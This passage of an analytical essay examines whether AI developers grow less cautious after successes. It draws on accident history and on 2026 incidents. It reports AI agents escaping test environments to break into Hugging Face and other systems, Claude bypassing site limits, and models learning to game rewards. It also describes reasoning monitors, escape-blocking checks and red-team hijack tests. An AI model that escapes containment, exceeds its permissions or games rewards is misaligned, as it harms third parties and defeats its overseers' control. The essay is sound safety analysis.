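OpenAI expanded its testing of one model in August 2026, as described below, but it did so because the model was unusually alarming, so this doesn't show that the company had gone back to six months of testing for ordinary releases.

### Four signs of drift

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are repeating a familiar pattern. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents, and argue that all four are at work in AI development at once:

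- Production pressure. Companies and countries are racing, so people who argue for caution have to overcome people who argue for speed.
- False assurance from prior success. Developers treat good test scores, and earlier releases without a catastrophe, as evidence that the next and more capable model is safe.
- Structural secrecy. The ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had handled small faults informally for years before the partial meltdown of 1979, so the people in charge did not learn how far practice had departed from procedure.
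- Weak outside oversight. AI developers define, run and enforce most of the safety tests on their own models, much as Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

False assurance is the most direct way that success leads to lost caution. The best evidence for it may be the accounts of researchers who left OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. Barkett and colleagues say that several such accounts describe standards eroding over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. These researchers knew the company well, but colleagues who thought the standards were adequate had less reason to resign or write about it.

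Competition could explain much of the rest. Barkett and colleagues' test is whether companies change their policies in response to safety information or to competitive events, and Anthropic did both within seven months. In February 2026, it dropped a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Its stated reason was competitive. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. By the end of August, Anthropic had paused some training because of safety incidents.

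AI developers also know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness won't prevent drift if the organization's structure stays the same, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. As with their historical cases, the four mechanisms show how a disaster could develop, but no one has yet counted the companies that had all four mechanisms and avoided disaster.

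### The incidents of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents provides some evidence about these mechanisms, and about whether OpenAI had normalized deviance.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes warnings that preceded the incident. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent communicating in a way it was not supposed to, and agents accessing the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. A security team fixed the faults it knew about, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face within a week.

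This resembles NASA's response to the first eroded O-ring in 1981, when engineers also thought they had found the cause and fixed it. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May, so they could hardly have come to accept it. Structural secrecy therefore fits OpenAI's account better than normalization does.

The company had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It had also switched off the safeguards that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Uber had similarly switched off the emergency braking in its test cars.

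OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to examine its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, the earliest of them in April. Anthropic had not noticed any of them until OpenAI's failure prompted the review, so its record had looked clean for about three months after the first incident.

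Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied largely on the test environment's configuration, which an outside evaluator had set up incorrectly. The table compares what the two companies lacked with what they had added or begun to add by the end of August.

| Company | Missing before the incidents | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Product safeguards and monitoring of the models' reasoning during these evaluations; clear rules for passing on warnings | Monitoring of all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools; stronger isolation; urgent alerts to staff who can stop a run |
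| Anthropic | Several layers of defence; real-time monitoring of most evaluations | An automated check that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person; stronger isolation; standards for outside evaluators |

By their own accounts, the companies had never extended these checks to this kind of work, so they had not removed them after a run of successes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that AI companies had put too little emphasis on using them. If they are right, the July incidents are evidence that caution was missing from the start rather than eroded by success.

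OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it had improved its monitoring and knew what to look for. A better test is whether the monitors would catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

### How much the incidents changed

Both companies made real sacrifices. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. When a serious alert arrives, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The burden of proof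 is therefore on those who want to continue, as it was under NASA's original rules.

Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, but it was slow to say so publicly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August. By then the training pause had lasted several weeks and most training had resumed, so it had probably begun before the statement Axios reported.

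These pauses were limited. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) noted that "neither is stopping". Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, said in late September that companies often ran models internally without the safeguards they used in public, and that outsiders could not fully trust them to report on safety. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed another escape that month and paused training for the second time in three months. The new checks had not prevented the escape, but OpenAI was still willing to stop work when something went wrong.

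Anthropic also responded firmly to less serious events. On 9 October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal effect and were much less serious than the earlier incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless briefed the White House, notified the agencies and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. In Dillon's terms, Anthropic treated these near misses as signs of vulnerability, when it could have taken the lack of harm as reassurance.

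Outside pressure probably contributed to OpenAI's disclosure of details about the break-in. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, and the company promised a technical report, which it published about five weeks later. Some critics thought OpenAI was also advertising. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the company's first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". An agent that breaks into another company's systems is a safety failure, but the break-in also shows customers and investors how capable the model is.

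### Successes that alarmed their makers

In at least two cases in 2026, a developer added checks because a model was impressively capable. The first was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic limited access to the model. In early April, it also began a company-wide security drive, because it thought that Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers and that its use of AI agents had outgrown existing controls. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work.

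This happened more than three months before the July disclosures, so those can't explain it. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos more widely and told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative".

Anthropic made another change in April, this time in response to warning signs during training. It had been producing training exercises for its models faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. It froze changes to the exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards.

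The second case was Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's safety policy already committed it to slow development in that situation, so the company was following its policy as well as reacting to the result.

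Astra played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the August finding about Astra came so soon afterward that the effects of the two are hard to separate. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had made them more urgent. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI suspended much of the work in which models could run code or use the internet. The Astra finding can't have prompted that suspension, because it came later. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools on the day it announced the finding. The two-week training pause could have been a response to either event.

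### Calls to slow down

AI executives also called for the whole industry to slow down, which is easier than slowing down alone. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI could soon build its own successors without human direction and proposed an international way to slow or pause development. It supported a pause only if several leading companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's statement was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

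Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, citing both a success and an incident as reasons to slow the development of more capable models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, largely because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

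Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits on AI progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the other two depend on others. It had also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to its records and staff (Anthropic). Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by 30 November.

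Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. A limit on every company would disadvantage the leader less than pausing alone, and might protect its lead. Amodei's support for a common limit is therefore weaker evidence of caution than his company's unilateral pauses, though this doesn't mean he is insincere. He also continued to reject a complete halt, and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism without arguing for it.

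OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal on 30 November. They wanted AI companies to agree on how far their systems could exceed human ability, and to raise the limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game this measure and that it missed much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's proposal would not limit any company until companies agreed to it and had a workable measure.

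### After the mathematical results of October

In October 2026, AI systems produced some of their most famous successes so far. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in computer science. Later that month, it released an AI proof of half of a Millennium Prize problem in physics and mathematics. If developers become less cautious as AI systems become more useful, these results gave them a strong reason to trust their systems more.

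Most of the changes that became public afterwards point the other way. Anthropic cut web access three days after the first results, but it did so in response to incidents. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had delayed training. The mathematical results may have strengthened the case for that delay, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. Both companies also released more capable models in November, so neither stopped in response to the October results.

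No public evidence shows that either company dropped a check because of the mathematics. But even if companies loosened checks as often as they tightened them, the public would probably hear less about the loosening. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the pauses, the new monitors and the embedded evaluators themselves, while the cut in OpenAI's testing time became public because people talked to a newspaper.

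On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about another mathematical success. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. In October, OpenAI had published its proofs for anyone to examine. The danger of the cryptographic findings is the obvious explanation for the secrecy, since the two sets of results drew on similar abilities and came only two months apart. Withholding a result protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it is not a check on the model that found it.

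### Useful successes and dangerous ones

This contrast suggests that caution decreases when a success shows that an AI system is useful and increases when a success shows that it is dangerous. The main successes at AI developers fit this hypothesis fairly well.

| Success | What it mainly showed | What developers did next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Danger | OpenAI released it in stages | Fear of misuse |
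| ChatGPT, 2022 | Usefulness | Google sought quicker reviews | Competition |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Danger | Anthropic limited access and moved staff to security | Cyber capability |
| Astra, 2026 | Danger | OpenAI slowed development and added monitoring | Cyber capability |
| Mathematical results, October 2026 | Usefulness | No clear change | None given |
| Cryptographic findings, December 2026 | Danger | Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods | Security |

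All four dangerous successes led to more caution. If more and less caution were equally likely, that would happen by chance one time in 16. But these cases are well known partly because the companies announced their precautions, and a dangerous ability that a company ignored would probably not be on the list. The evidence for the other half of the hypothesis is even weaker. It consists of one case in which a rival became less cautious and one with no clear change.

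OpenAI's shorter tests also fit poorly, because the company cut testing time while its models were becoming more capable of harm as well as more useful. The tester thought this was a reason for more caution. Competition may have outweighed the danger because the danger was still a forecast, whereas Mythos and Astra produced specific results that their makers could examine.

Developers also have some freedom to decide whether a success shows usefulness or danger. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and AI that speeds up AI research is both Anthropic's product and the first reason Amodei gave for slowing down. In a fair test, people who did not know what happened next would rate each success for usefulness and danger.

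A company that becomes more careful after noticing a danger may still protect itself mainly against that danger. The security drive Anthropic began in April focused on access to its systems, theft and its own use of agents. According to the company, the drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The earliest of the incidents it discovered in July had also taken place in April.

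## Working practices that keep attention on rare failures

Anthropic overlooked evaluations in its security drive while nobody there had noticed anything going wrong with them. Other industries have developed working habits that make people look for trouble where things seem fine. Researchers have mostly tested these habits on ordinary mistakes, so we have to infer much of their effect on rare disasters.

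### Reviewing successes as well as failures

In an after-event review, people reconstruct what they did, work out why they got the result they did, and decide what to change. Reviewing a success counteracts the habit of taking credit for luck, because people have to explain which of their decisions produced it.

In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) tested this on 98 soldiers in an elite Israeli unit who were learning to navigate. Each soldier memorized a route, walked it alone, and then spent about 15 minutes reviewing the exercise with a commander. In one company, the commanders asked only about failures, as usual. In the other, they also asked which decisions had led to the successful parts.

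The researchers interviewed ten soldiers from each company. Before the experiment, the soldiers gave about seven causes for a failure but only four for a success. After a week, those who had reviewed both successes and failures gave about seven causes for a success, while the others still gave four. When the second company switched to reviewing both, its soldiers also gave about seven. People can evidently examine their successes in some depth when asked.

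The evidence that this made them better navigators is weaker. Over three exercises, the average score rose from 46 to 76 in the company that reviewed both successes and failures, and from 54 to 71 in the company that reviewed only failures. Ellis and Davidi call the difference in improvement significant, but their test statistic falls just short of the usual 5% significance threshold. The company that improved more also started lower, and different commanders ran the reviews in each company. The army refused to allow a comparison group without reviews.

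*Systematic reflection* (Ellis, Carette and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which people who had succeeded improved most when they reviewed only their mistakes, while people who had failed improved most when they reviewed both their correct and their mistaken actions. Reviewing only mistakes may work better after a success because a good result makes errors easier to admit. If so, the days after a celebrated success are a good time to ask what went wrong.

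Good evidence supports reviews in general. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations, which would put the average person who had reviews ahead of about 79% of people who had none. But these studies measured how well people learned a task, and a soldier who navigates better is not necessarily more alert to a disaster he has never seen.

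Reviews fail when nobody acts on them. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes an executive who read the review of a failed project and realized that the team was "discovering" mistakes it had already made twice. Reviews also seem to help less under production pressure. *After-action reviews* (2010), a study of 67 firefighting crews, found that crews that held more reviews generally thought their organization took safety more seriously, but this link disappeared at very busy stations.

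### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling TWA's.

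NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes the US government's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report dangers they notice to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. Two analysts read each report within five working days. NASA removes the names and destroys the original report. It can't order a correction, so it alerts whoever can fix the problem.

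People who file reports get some protection. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the aviation regulator waives its penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days, did not commit it deliberately, and had no violation on record in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System uses reports of near misses to warn other organizations before people come to see those near misses as successes. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA admits that the benefits are hard to measure, because nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. The number of reports doesn't reliably measure danger either, since it may rise because flying has become riskier or because people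 have become more honest.

Even airlines, with all these reports, learn selectively. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied how US airlines responded to accidents and near misses. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but changed their procedures after a near miss only when it showed obvious signs of major risk. Madsen thought airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that apparently harmless ones could still be "slipping through the cracks".

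Managers can help people recognize near misses by emphasizing safety. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, by Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues, examined anomaly reports from NASA's uncrewed missions. Staff reported more near misses when the organization put more emphasis on safety and when more was at stake in the project. Those missions might have had more near misses to report, but in the researchers' laboratory experiments, emphasizing safety and raising the stakes each made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. Emphasizing safety takes few resources, though people may stop believing the message if managers praise safety and then promote whoever launches fastest.

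AI companies had only a draft of such a system in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that the coalition behind it had more than 120 members, including Nvidia and Cisco. Members would have to report an AI system that breaks into someone else's computers, even if they believed it was working in a simulation. They would send a first confidential report within four business days and an update on repairs within 90. They would also keep the agent's prompts and a record of its actions, which an Nvidia executive compared to an aircraft's flight recorder.

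The aviation system works because it gives people legal protection in exchange for reporting, but SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that report. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot who once reported his own incident says he trusted NASA because it had neither enforcement powers nor a commercial interest. SAFE's drafters want independent governance, but they include companies that sell AI products. A duty to report also does nothing about incidents that nobody notices. Anthropic could not have reported its April break-ins until it found them in July.

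Public collections of AI failures already exist, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) adds one that records how each agent failed. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that such collections rely mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive details investigators need, such as the agent's reasoning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that companies may under-report failures if the details expose their intellectual property. It suggests broad categories for public reports and fuller information for people who must reproduce the failure, which seems a sensible compromise.

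### Planting faults for reviewers to find

Airport security has faced the low-prevalence effect for decades, because almost no bags contain a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out straight away whether they caught it. The planted images make threats less rare on the screen, and the feedback shows screeners mistakes they would otherwise never discover.

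There is fairly good laboratory evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching artificial baggage images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, several remedies failed, but short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again.

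It's much harder to show that planted images help screeners catch real weapons, because nobody knows how many real weapons get through. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got banned items past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although US airports had been using planted images for years. Those tests covered searches of people as well as bags, so they are not a direct test of the method, but they show that using it doesn't guarantee that screeners will catch banned items.

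Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for people who review AI agents. A company would plant known errors in an agent's output and give a reviewer who missed them a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's permission study shows that this is technically easy.

The threshold model from the discussion of reviewers gives a rough estimate of the trade-off between catching dangerous requests and stopping safe ones. Suppose ten of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, and a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible catches only one of them. Adding 100 planted dangerous requests would make about 10% of the queue dangerous. The same reviewer should then catch between four and five of the ten real dangerous requests, but would also stop about 18 safe requests instead of fewer than one. A team that punishes false alarms would lose most of this benefit.

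Planted faults also measure attention, though not very precisely for one person. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, so disciplining someone over one month's results would be unfair. If ten reviewers catch 160 of 200 between them, the range for the team is about 74% to 85%.

Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted errors, in which case their scores improve while real faults still get through. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this, and about managers who use the data for surveillance. Someone has to keep inventing new faults, including subtle ones, and make sure a planted error never reaches a customer.

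### Imagining the failure before a launch

In a premortem, a team about to launch a project imagines that the project has already failed badly. Each person writes down reasons for the failure before the group discusses them. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. It counters overconfidence and gives people with doubts a respectable way to voice them. An engineer at Thiokol who objected to the Challenger launch had to oppose his managers, who in a premortem would have asked him for objections.

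In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave more reasons for an outcome, and more specific ones, when they treated it as certain. It mattered little whether the outcome was in the past or the future. Klein cited the study as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it, but the researchers didn't check whether the extra reasons were right.

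In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to judge a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, or criticized it in the ordinary way. Less confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and we don't know whether they were, because nobody put the plan into practice.

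These experiments don't show that premortems prevent accidents, but a premortem takes only an hour of a team's time, so it is worth trying before a dangerous launch. It will achieve little if the launch date is already fixed, or if nobody has to test the failures that people think of. Its value also depends on who takes part. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a premortem at OpenAI would have helped most if it had included someone from the team that noticed the warning signs in May.

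### Preoccupation with failure

A seaman on the American aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* once reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the seaman received a commendation at a ceremony on deck.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use such stories to explain "preoccupation with failure", one of five habits they attribute to high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. People in these organizations treat a small lapse as a sign that something larger may be wrong. This works against the normalization of deviance because people have to explain anomalies they might otherwise get used to. Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* describes a more routine version at airlines, where most flight safety investigators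 never visit a crash site and spend much of their time on reports of minor incidents.

The main weakness of this research is that it describes good performers without proving what made them good. Suppose 100 organizations each have a 1% chance of disaster every year, whatever their habits. After 20 years, about 82 will have a clean record. A researcher who visits only those 82 will probably find some impressive habits, but would have to visit the other 18 to learn whether they had the same habits.

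In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear weapons force, which seemed to have an excellent record, and found a series of dangerous near misses that people had played down. An organization's reputation for reliability may therefore come partly from good luck and incomplete records.

The habit may still be worth copying, since it makes sense and the aviation evidence is at least consistent with it. But an AI company whose agents take millions of actions can't investigate every odd one. After a success, it will be tempted to investigate only the ones that already look dangerous, as the airlines did.

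### Replacing tired reviewers with automated checks

Breaks and rotation can prevent only misses caused by fatigue, which were a small part of the total in Anthropic's study. Boredom doesn't affect an automated check, and the one in that study missed about an eighth as many dangerous commands as people did. An organization using it could therefore let its agents do almost eight times as much work before the expected number of accidents returned to its old level.

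So far, increased use seems to have offset only a little of this gain. Anthropic says that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more code changes, though these teams may have been busier to begin with. The larger risk is that a company gives its agents more dangerous work because the check exists, which would increase both the number of misses and the harm from each one.

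The check needs testing as much as the reviewers did. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and told Anthropic which ones got through. After Anthropic made changes, Apollo tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated check caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. An update can evidently make a check miss attacks it used to catch, even when it improves the check overall.

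A perfect score can also lead people to give the check too much credit. In another evaluation, outside testers made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded while the automated check was on. But with the check off, only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so the models resisted nearly all of them without it. The result is good news about the whole system, but it is very little evidence of how much the check contributed.

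People can gradually come to trust a checker too much, as they can with an agent. If users complain about needless blocks, developers may loosen the checker slightly. When nothing bad happens, managers may stop asking people to review the actions it checks. Anthropic's system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which leaves the awkward cases to a person who has probably had little recent practice. That person may pay more attention because the request is unusual, but this needs testing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

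### A routine for the month after a success

Suppose a bank's AI agent wins praise in the newspapers for uncovering a fraud that the bank's investigators had missed for years. Until now the agent has recommended which accounts to freeze, and ten reviewers have made the decisions. The directors want to let it freeze accounts without human approval. A rare but disastrous error could then lock thousands of innocent customers out of their accounts on payday.

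1. On the first day, the team leader announces that the agent's permissions and the reviewers' workload will stay as they are for a month.
2. In the first week, each reviewer writes down alone why the agent succeeded, and the team spends an hour comparing answers. They then look for mistakes within the success, such as innocent people the agent accused along the way, and note the conditions it depended on.
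3. Someone from outside the project spends two days searching the logs for near misses. If a reviewer stopped the agent from freezing a hospital's account, the record says that the bank almost froze a hospital's account. Staff can add their own mistakes without being punished for them.
4. In the second week, the team holds an hour-long premortem with people from payments and customer service. It is a year later, and the bank has had to apologize to 30,000 customers. Each likely cause gets a test and a named person to run it.
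5. From then on, each reviewer gets about 20 planted errors a month, some obvious and some subtle. The team leader tells them about the plants in advance and uses the results to judge the team as a whole.
6. If the bank adds an automated check, it gives the check 100 new planted errors a month. Suppose the check normally misses 11% of them. An alarm at 18 or more misses would go off by chance about once in 40 months, and would catch a rise to 20% in nearly three months out of four.
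7. At the end of the month, the directors receive the near misses, the catch rates and the results of the premortem's tests on the same page as the money the agent has saved.

If a planted error takes two minutes to review, the first month requires about 43 hours of work from the bank, less than 3% of the ten reviewers' working time. This excludes the tests, the time spent inventing the errors and the guests' time at the premortem.

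## Rules fixed in advance and independent checks

At the end of that month the bank's directors have good evidence, but they can still decide how much weight to give it, and they have just read about their agent in the newspapers. A precommitment would have settled the decision earlier. In January, for example, the directors could have resolved that the agent would not freeze accounts on its own until it had made several thousand recommendations with no more than one serious error.

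The January rule settles what evidence will count before anyone has a success to be impressed by. When the agent uncovers the famous fraud in June, that counts as one good recommendation among thousands. The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to drop the check, so missing data favours waiting, whereas it favoured launching on the night before Challenger's launch.

A fixed rule also makes drift easier to see. Suppose managers cut reviewers' time by 20% after every good quarter. Each cut looks modest compared with the previous quarter's level, but after five cuts the reviewers have a third of their original time. If the directors had required new tests before review time could fall more than 40% below its original level, managers could not have made the third cut without those tests.

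None of this helps if the directors can repeal the rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient. AI developers have been writing such rules since 2023, so there is some evidence about whether they keep them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first public framework in which an AI developer set out the dangerous abilities it would test for and the safeguards each one would require. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew its safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

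The policy had some effect. In May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, it switched on stricter safeguards without waiting for proof that the risk was high. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, doubts that the company would have made its models so hard to misuse for this purpose without the policy (Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

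But Anthropic also loosened the policy in small steps. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the company once finished its three-monthly tests three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the same month it switched on the stricter safeguards, it no longer required them to stop sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a higher one.

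Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes, and some were good, such as that rushed tests can be worse than infrequent ones. The company also published a report on the sabotage risks of its latest model, even though it had concluded that the model was below the old threshold. But the airline that greased its tail screws less and less often also had reasons, so having reasons for a change does not show that it is safe.

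The promise to pause went in the rewrite of 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too much to call the risk low and too little to call it high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
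- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research institute, had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky describes another problem that could affect any strict precommitment. Declaring a model dangerous would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models fell below the danger threshold. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but a company that would have to stop work if it found danger has a reason not to look very closely.

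Critics mostly accept that the old promise was unworkable, but they object that people relied on it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, and since 2024 a clause had let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think the company should be honest rather than leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

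Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Anthropic decides whether either condition applies. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated method for finding holes in its safeguards almost three months early. Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself.

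In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the general release of new models because its filters against misuse were not good enough, although no promise required it to do so. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the delay could run past January. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Six weeks probably isn't long enough to settle whether he was wrong, and the cost is unclear because Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

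### Whether success was the reason

Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed its decision to drop the promise on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic did not cite its record of safe releases as a reason, so judging by the documents, this is a case of competition eroding caution.

I still think success played an indirect part. No company gives up a promise that places no burden on it, and this one was almost no burden while the models were weak. By 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the highest thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to meet the matching security requirements in that time without something like a pause, potentially for years. Better models had made the rule harder to keep, so the company could have reason to give it up even if nobody there believed that the danger had shrunk.

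OpenAI left itself open to the same competitive pressure in April 2025. In the new version of its Preparedness Framework, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also committed to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

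Clauses like this make a rule more realistic, but they also make each company's rules depend on what the others do. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of releasing a risky system in a given year, independently of the others. There is then a 41% chance that at least one will give the others a reason to loosen their rules.

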